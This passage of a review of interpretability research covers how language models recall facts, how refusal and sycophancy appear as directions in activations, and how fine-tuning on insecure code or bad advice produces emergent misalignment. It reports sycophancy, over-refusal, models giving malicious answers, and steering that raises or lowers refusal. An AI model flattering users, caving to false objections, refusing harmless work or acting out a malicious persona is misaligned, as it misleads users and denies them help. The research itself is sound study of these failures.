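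Petroni and colleagues worded each relation in only one way, and argued that their scores were a lower bound because a model might succeed with another wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested the effect of wording in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), using 328 wordings of 38 relations. For Adriaan Pauw, who came from Amsterdam, BERT-large answered "Amsterdam" when the sentence used "was born in", "Madagascar" when it used "is native to", and "Luxembourg" when it described him as "a ___-born person".

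The model gave the same answer to only 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases, even though it had to choose from a short list of suitable answers. It was right 48.1% of the time with one standard wording, but right on every wording for only 29.5% of facts. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.1% on both accuracy measures.

As with the shift ciphers, a model may therefore use different mechanisms for different prompts, even when they ask for the same fact. Elazar and colleagues also found that activations in the models' last layer clustered more by a sentence's wording than by its subject. However, the strength of this clustering was mostly unrelated to how consistently a model answered, so it did not explain the inconsistency.

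### Tracing one fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went looking for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It needs a fact that the model already gets right, such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The probabilities below come from a later use of the method by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

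1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. The researcher stores its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** She adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The rest of the sentence still calls for a city, but the model has lost track of which one, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
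3. **Restored run.** She adds the same noise, but at one position and layer she puts back the activations from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, those activations carried information that the noise had destroyed.

She repeats the third step for each position and layer. The effect of restoring a particular place is

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

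Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the last position in the final layers recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. Restoring the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle", also had a large effect in the middle layers, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. An effect at this token makes sense because it is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name.

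Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs work like a memory that takes a subject and returns what the model associates with it. In their account, a weight matrix $W$ in the MLP turns a key vector $k$, which identifies the subject, into a value vector $v$, which holds its properties:

$$Wk \approx v.$$

If this is right, changing one entry in the memory should change one fact. They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then adjusts the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces that value, while changing the other entries as little as possible.

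A good edit should hold when the prompt is reworded, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects. Elazar and colleagues had shown that rewording was a serious problem, and Meng and colleagues built their test partly from the paraphrases in that earlier work. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer of GPT-2 XL.

| Test after an edit | ROME | Fine-tuning |
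|---|---|---|
| New answer beats the old one | 100% | 100% |
| New answer beats the old one after rewording | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| Similar subjects keep their correct answer | 75.4% | 40.4% |

The unedited model scored 78.1% on the last test, so ROME did little damage to similar facts. Edits also worked best, on average, at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

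### Editing a fact somewhere else

The agreement was between averages, which can match even if the method is wrong about individual facts. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually make their changes. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing found a strong effect for that fact.

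They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raised the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 51% would score 0.5. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

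These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and another model. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject. The last of these is very close to what tracing does. Across all these versions, tracing never accounted for more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

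The "location" of a fact can therefore mean at least three things:

- where activations carry information about the answer during a particular run;
- which weights put that information there;
- where a change to the weights would change the answer.

Causal tracing mainly addresses where a model holds the information about a fact, while editing addresses where a change can alter the model's answer. These locations can differ because each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. The tracing results may still be correct about where the information is, and they helped identify the subject's last token as a good position to edit, but they don't show which layer to edit for a given fact.

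Later editing methods kept the original assumption that early and middle MLPs play a decisive role in recall. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME and three successors, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, as building on this finding. Keeping the assumption makes some sense because those layers are good places to edit on average, even if tracing is a poor guide to individual facts.

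### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how recall works, as well as where it happens, because of the mismatch between tracing and editing. They followed information through GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Their main method was to stop the last position from attending to chosen words over several consecutive layers and measure how much the probability of the answer fell. They concluded that recall usually takes three steps.

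1. **The model gathers facts about the subject.** At the last token of the subject, the early MLPs add many related properties to the stream. When the researchers converted this stream into words at a late layer of GPT-2, "Iron Man" yielded "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". For a typical subject, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling the early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.
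2. **The relation reaches the last position.** Information from words such as "is owned by" moves there first. Blocking it lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%.
3. **Attention extracts the answer.** The last position now contains information about what kind of property is wanted, and attention heads use it to pick that property out of the subject's stream. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

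The third step, extraction, has to select the answer from many candidates. Just before it, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words suggested by the subject's stream. Extraction also explains why it is hard to find a single location for a fact. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the researchers found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. Facts therefore seem to be spread over early MLPs and later attention heads, and an edit could interfere at several points.

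This account fits most of the evidence but not all of it. Attention layers extracted the answer in only 68% of GPT-2's correct predictions, and the step that converts activations into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but found that recall depended more on attention in Qwen-family models. GPT-2 and GPT-J are small and old by the standards of 2026, so it would be risky to assume that a current chatbot recalls facts in the same layers, or even with the same components.

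### The reversal curse

Both accounts of the mechanism start with the subject, and neither provides an obvious way to get from the properties back to the subject. A behavioural experiment showed how much this can matter.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. The training data had 30 facts with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions, using wordings that had not appeared in training.

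| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time" could not name her when asked who directed it. It gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better. Training on other facts stated in both orders, which might have taught a model that such facts are reversible, did not help either.

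The pattern was similar but less extreme for real facts. When asked for a parent of one of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity for only 33% of the parent-child pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked who her son was. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated these facts in each order.

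A memory with keys and values makes the failure less surprising. Suppose the key for Daphne Barrington is $k = (1, 0)$ and the value for her film is $v = (0, 1)$. The simplest matrix that stores the link is

$$W = vk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $Wk = (0, 1)$, which is the film. But $Wv = (0, 0)$, so looking up the film returns nothing. A real network would need a second entry with the film as the key. The account also fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt, because attention can copy the name from the prompt without looking it up in the weights.

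The memory account does not explain why training fails to write the second entry. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on "A is B", the adjustment depends only on predicting B from A. It may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing in that step encourages the model to add information about A to its representation of B. Other research supports an explanation based on training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns to predict the next token, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names and similar phrases intact, and found that this greatly improved performance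 on reversed questions.

Meng and colleagues came close to predicting the reversal curse. They listed as a limit of ROME that its edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. They did not go on to ask whether ordinary training also stores facts in one direction. Instead, two of Berglund's co-authors, Asa Cooper Stickland and Mikita Balesni, came across the curse during an earlier behavioural project. Berglund and colleagues call the research on editing and recall "circumstantial evidence" and present their own experiment as the direct test.

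The order of discovery is therefore mixed. Research on model internals contained a strong hint of the behaviour, but the hint attracted little attention until someone found the behaviour. The mechanism then helped explain it, although much of the explanation came from the training objective.

### Questions that take two steps

Language models also have trouble combining facts. A model may correctly name the performer of "Imagine" (John Lennon) and Lennon's spouse (Yoko Ono), but fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Press and colleagues had measured such failures through behaviour alone. The failures could occur because the model never works out the intermediate answer, or because it does but cannot use it.

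Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked inside models in *Hopping Too Late* and found that the models work out "John Lennon" in the early layers and begin the second step only in later ones. The second step may then come too late to use information stored in earlier layers. For example, if the information about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10 but the model does not arrive at "John Lennon" until layer 15, it cannot go back to look up his wife, because each token passes through the layers once, in order.

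To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could process them again. This corrected many of the model's wrong answers. They counted a question as corrected if any of the copies they tried worked, so the result shows that the model could often complete the missing step, but it doesn't establish a single reliable repair. It is still good evidence against the idea that the model lacked one of the facts.

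This explanation also predicts that writing out the intermediate answer will help. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the name enters at the first layer and the model can look up his wife in the usual way. Behavioural tests could confirm the improvement, but could not easily distinguish this cause from others, such as the extra computation involved in a longer answer.

Models sometimes have enough layers to retrieve one fact and then use it to retrieve another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. Late retrieval therefore explains some failures to combine facts, but it is not a general limit on combining them.

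### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Fill-in-the-blank tests force a model to answer. A chatbot can also say that it doesn't know, or it can make up an answer, which people often call hallucination. The three-step account does not cover this choice, because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), by Ferrando and colleagues, used sparse autoencoders to look for internal signs that a model recognises a person, film, city or song. They found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, and others to names it cannot. Steering with these features could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders had been trained on the model before its chat training, which suggests that chat training made use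 of a distinction the model could already draw.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks it a question, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers that he plays basketball. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default features active, so the model replies that it cannot answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

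This mechanism may explain why a model sometimes invents an answer when it recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers.

A behavioural researcher could test this explanation without access to the model's activations. If the explanation is right, a model that lacks the requested fact should invent an answer more often for fairly well-known people than for unknown ones. The researcher would have to choose the questions carefully, because a model that misses an obscure detail about a celebrity may be guessing for a different reason.

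## Refusal and sycophancy: behaviours traced to directions in activations

A chatbot that declines to describe Michael Batkin, an invented person, does so because it lacks information. Chatbots also refuse requests that seem harmful, and they often tell users what the users seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Researchers measured both behaviours before looking for an internal basis, the order that Krakauer and colleagues recommend. When they looked inside the models, they found that "refusal" and "sycophancy" each probably covered more than one thing.

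### Measuring sycophancy

In 2022 Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first introduced themselves, for instance by describing their politics. The models tended to pick answers that suited the user. Few people begin a question with their biography, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on four tasks closer to ordinary use:

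- **Feedback.** The assistant commented on an argument, a poem or a maths solution. Its comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- **Challenges.** After the assistant answered a question, the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answers.** The user suggested an answer but admitted to being unsure. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
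- **Repeated mistakes.** The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

The researchers used only poems that the assistants could attribute correctly, so that ignorance of a poem's author would not be mistaken for sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of its sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document that covers the withdrawal and a training reward aimed at the behaviour.

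### The link to human preferences

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like to hear that they are right, this training could make the assistant sycophantic.

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 such pairs. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the comparisons to predict which answer people chose:

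$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much people care about that feature. If the answers differ only in that A has more of a feature with weight 0.24, people choose A about 56% of the time.

That is roughly the largest effect any single feature had. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also preferred truthful answers. The preference model used to train Claude 2 was less reliable when a user stated a misconception. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer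 still scored higher 45% of the time.

Human preferences therefore seem to contribute to sycophancy, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of its training began. Research from 2026 attributes more of the sycophancy to earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models throughout training and found that sycophancy was largely in place after pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, and that training on preferences often changed it little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

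Part of the disagreement may come from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved models from five families. Every base model (pretrained only) deferred to claims in the prompt. Capitulation, or dropping an answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training. Yao and colleagues separated the two by testing behaviour at different stages of training, without needing to look inside the models.

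### Computing a direction

A researcher can find a direction for sycophancy in the way that Zou and colleagues found one for honesty, by subtracting the average activations for ordinary answers from the average for sycophantic ones. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. Two sycophantic answers give (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two other answers give (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average (2, 1). The direction is

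$$w = (6, 3) - (2, 1) = (4, 2).$$

The researcher can score any activation vector by multiplying it by $w$ entry by entry and adding the results. The sycophantic average scores 30 and the other average scores 10. A new answer at (5, 3) scores 26, so it looks more like the sycophantic ones. She can also steer the model by replacing an activation vector $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the vector (2, 1) becomes (4, 2), halfway to the sycophantic average.

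As with honesty, the choice of examples matters. If the sycophantic answers also contained more praise, $w$ would partly be a direction for praise.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, limited this problem by using pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer letter of a multiple-choice question. They then steered two chat models with the resulting vectors. The table shows how the sycophancy vector affected the models' answers to new questions.

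| Test of sycophancy | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sycophantic option (13-billion-parameter model) | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-4's rating of open-ended answers, out of 10 (7-billion-parameter model) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

With the sycophancy vector added, the smaller model called eating only dessert at every meal "a great idea", but it warned about sugar and fat when the vector was subtracted. On the larger model's multiple-choice test, however, adding the vector slightly reduced sycophancy instead of increasing it. Adding a refusal vector raised the larger model's probability of the refusing option from 78% to 86% but left the ratings of the smaller model's open-ended answers unchanged. One successful demonstration of steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction controls a behaviour in general.

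In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic automated the method. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, their procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The procedure produces contrasting groups of responses and takes the difference between their average activations. Researchers can use the resulting vector to suppress or monitor the trait.

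*Persona Vectors* also reported that the further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors, the more the corresponding trait tended to change in its answers. This complements the steering results because training produced the movement, rather than a researcher adding the vector. The correlation suggests that the vector tracks something that changes with the trait, but it does not show that the movement caused the change.

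### One direction for refusal

A chatbot can wrongly answer a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. The second mistake is called over-refusal. Testers have to measure both, since a model that refused everything would never answer a harmful request but would be useless. They often count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is quick but does not show whether the rest of the answer is harmful or even coherent.

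In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction that largely accounted for whether the model refused harmful requests. Interventions showed that this direction was a cause of refusal.

This was a striking result, given how many forms refusal takes, but it was limited in scope. Each model had its own direction, which the researchers derived by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. They did not test whether the same direction explains why a model declines a question too vague to answer.

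Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several independent ones. They also found concept cones, which are whole regions of activation space in which every direction affects refusal. The single direction that Arditi and colleagues found may therefore be one of many that affect refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues warn that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may combine them, so only interventions can show that they are independent.

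### Judging harm and refusing

A model might refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful, or it might classify the request correctly and refuse anyway. Both errors look the same in the model's output. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish them in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

They first averaged the models' activations separately for harmful requests correctly refused and harmless requests correctly answered. They then checked which average the activations for mishandled requests resembled, both at the end of the user's request and just before the reply.

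| Mistake | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. They computed a direction from each position. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the two directions did different things.

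They therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model a harmless request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This result, which depended on a new behavioural test, is good evidence that the two directions represent different things.

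Zhao and colleagues describe the harmfulness measure as the model's internal belief, and they tested it as a way to classify requests. It correctly identified 100%, 79% and 92% of the over-refused requests as harmless in the three models. It was less reliable on harmful requests that the models had answered, identifying 94% as harmful in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The evidence that models recognise a request as harmless but refuse it is therefore stronger than the evidence that they recognise harm but comply. Calling the measure a belief also goes further than the evidence, since these tests do not distinguish believing something from accepting it as a basis for action.

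### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two chatbot behaviours that users may see as the same fault, agreeing with users' mistakes and calling them brilliant, share an internal basis. It also included genuine agreement, in which the user is right. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic provided that the model gives 6 when asked neutrally, whereas agreeing with a user who claims 6 is genuine agreement. Either answer may also contain praise.

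The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour at each layer and compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both of them at every layer. The model seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish the two kinds later, even though both repeat the user's answer.

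Steering the same model changed mainly the intended behaviour. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

This supports separating praise from agreement, but it is less convincing evidence for separating sycophantic from genuine agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. A direction that increased all agreement would therefore have raised only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum. Vennemeyer and colleagues decreased genuine agreement instead of increasing it, but sycophantic agreement was already near zero and could hardly fall.

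A harder set of questions gives a better test because, before steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%. On these questions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem separable, though less cleanly than the table suggests.

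Even if sycophancy has separate parts, earlier researchers could steer it with one vector because a single vector can change several parts at once. In the two-number example, suppose the first number rises with agreement and the second with praise. Adding the vector (4, 2) then increases both, although a researcher with better-matched examples could have found (4, 0) for agreement and (0, 2) for praise. A company that suppressed only praise might release a model that flatters its users less but accepts just as many of their mistakes.

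The idea of measuring the parts of sycophancy separately came before the internal evidence that supported it. Sharma and colleagues had used four tests and found that some forms of sycophancy rose while others fell as they optimised answers for the preference model. Vennemeyer and colleagues also had to define agreement and praise before they could sort their examples. Some of the same researchers later developed a behavioural measure of flattery in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which found that most flattery exaggerates the quality of the user's work. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues against a single sycophancy score because two models with the same score may need different corrections.

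### A mechanism or a handle?

Bechtel's definition of a mechanism includes parts, their operations and their organisation, and a direction is at most one of the parts. Arditi and colleagues' title uses "mediated", the kind of filler verb that Krakauer and colleagues object to. The objection is only partly fair here, because in causal research "mediate" means to lie on the path from a cause to its effect, and interventions can test whether a direction does. But knowing that a direction lies on the path does not explain how the model computes it from a request or how later layers turn it into an apology.

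The strongest evidence that steering can hide a mechanism comes from Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as human. The similarity between two directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them had nearly the same effect: the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless.

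At the highest strength reported for Gemma 2, the model refused at least 92% of both. Such a high refusal rate would make differences between directions hard to see, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues found a possible explanation using sparse autoencoders, which showed that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features and that each also had more specialised ones.

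A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that all 11 directions were the same. This supports the behaviour-first complaint that changing a behaviour does not amount to understanding it. But telling the directions apart involved both describing the refusals better and looking more closely at the model's features.

Directions can still contribute to an explanation. Zhao and colleagues' two directions begin to show how refusal is organised, with information about harm at one point and a tendency to refuse at a later one. They also suggest that much over-refusal comes from the later step, so teaching a model to recognise harm better might not correct it. A tester could look for the same problem without examining activations, by asking the model whether a request it had just refused was harmful. But the model might work out its answer anew, in which case the answer would not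 show what had caused the refusal.

Directions are also useful for measurement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used sycophancy directions to examine training data, and found that for every model, the four most sycophantic datasets contained example answers, not preferences. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looked for the places in a model where the change from a correct to an incorrect answer is easiest to detect and steer. Identifying those heads reveals part of the mechanism, but researchers would still need to find out what information the heads take from the user's objection and how it overrides the original answer.

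## Emergent misalignment: a surprising behaviour and the search for its cause

Refusal and sycophancy were familiar behaviours before anyone looked for them in a model's activations, but emergent misalignment was a surprise. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. By June, researchers at OpenAI had found features inside GPT-4o that could increase or suppress the behaviour.

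### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for if they had one wish. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

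GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, was 4.7%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the Qwen experiment in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* and got 6.6%, which is consistent with the original rate given a sample of 400 answers.

The original experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on either dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, and whether the code implied bad intentions seemed to matter.

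In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that models in the teaching control could also be misaligned. When they put the eight questions into prompts that resembled the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code still gave almost none.

Betley and colleagues also compared their models with jailbroken ones, which comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to the eight questions but showed no strong sign of misalignment on a standard jailbreaking test.

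### Comparing features before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the behaviour was not specific to code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. They then looked for what the training had changed inside the model.

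1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and used a sparse autoencoder to turn its middle-layer activations into 2.1 million features.
2. For each feature $i$, they calculated how much its average activation had risen:
$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\text{ before}}.$$
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
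4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play a character. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This result is less impressive because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the same misaligned models.

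Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to hand over insecure code without warning, so strengthening the features for such a character reduces the loss when fine-tuning on such code. The same character also answers other questions maliciously. Some of the evidence for this was behavioural. After training that rewarded bad answers, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

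The steering results also hold in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning, and randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. But how far a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered the model, so the rise in step 2 helps find candidate features but is a poor guide to their importance.

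The variety of features also led Wang and colleagues to re-examine the behaviour, measuring several kinds of misconduct separately instead of using a single misalignment score. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad advice also misbehaved in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion by testing eight behaviours separately. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong, and a model with a low overall rate could still show a large change in one behaviour.

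### How much do misaligned models share?

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reached a similar result in the same month without a sparse autoencoder. They computed a direction by contrasting a misaligned model's aligned answers with its misaligned ones, much as others had done for sycophancy. Adding this direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them more aligned. Directions computed from different models were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

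*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) looked for shared components as well. It used three versions of a small Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards the misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

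| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, and the medical version remained fairly misaligned, so other components must contribute.

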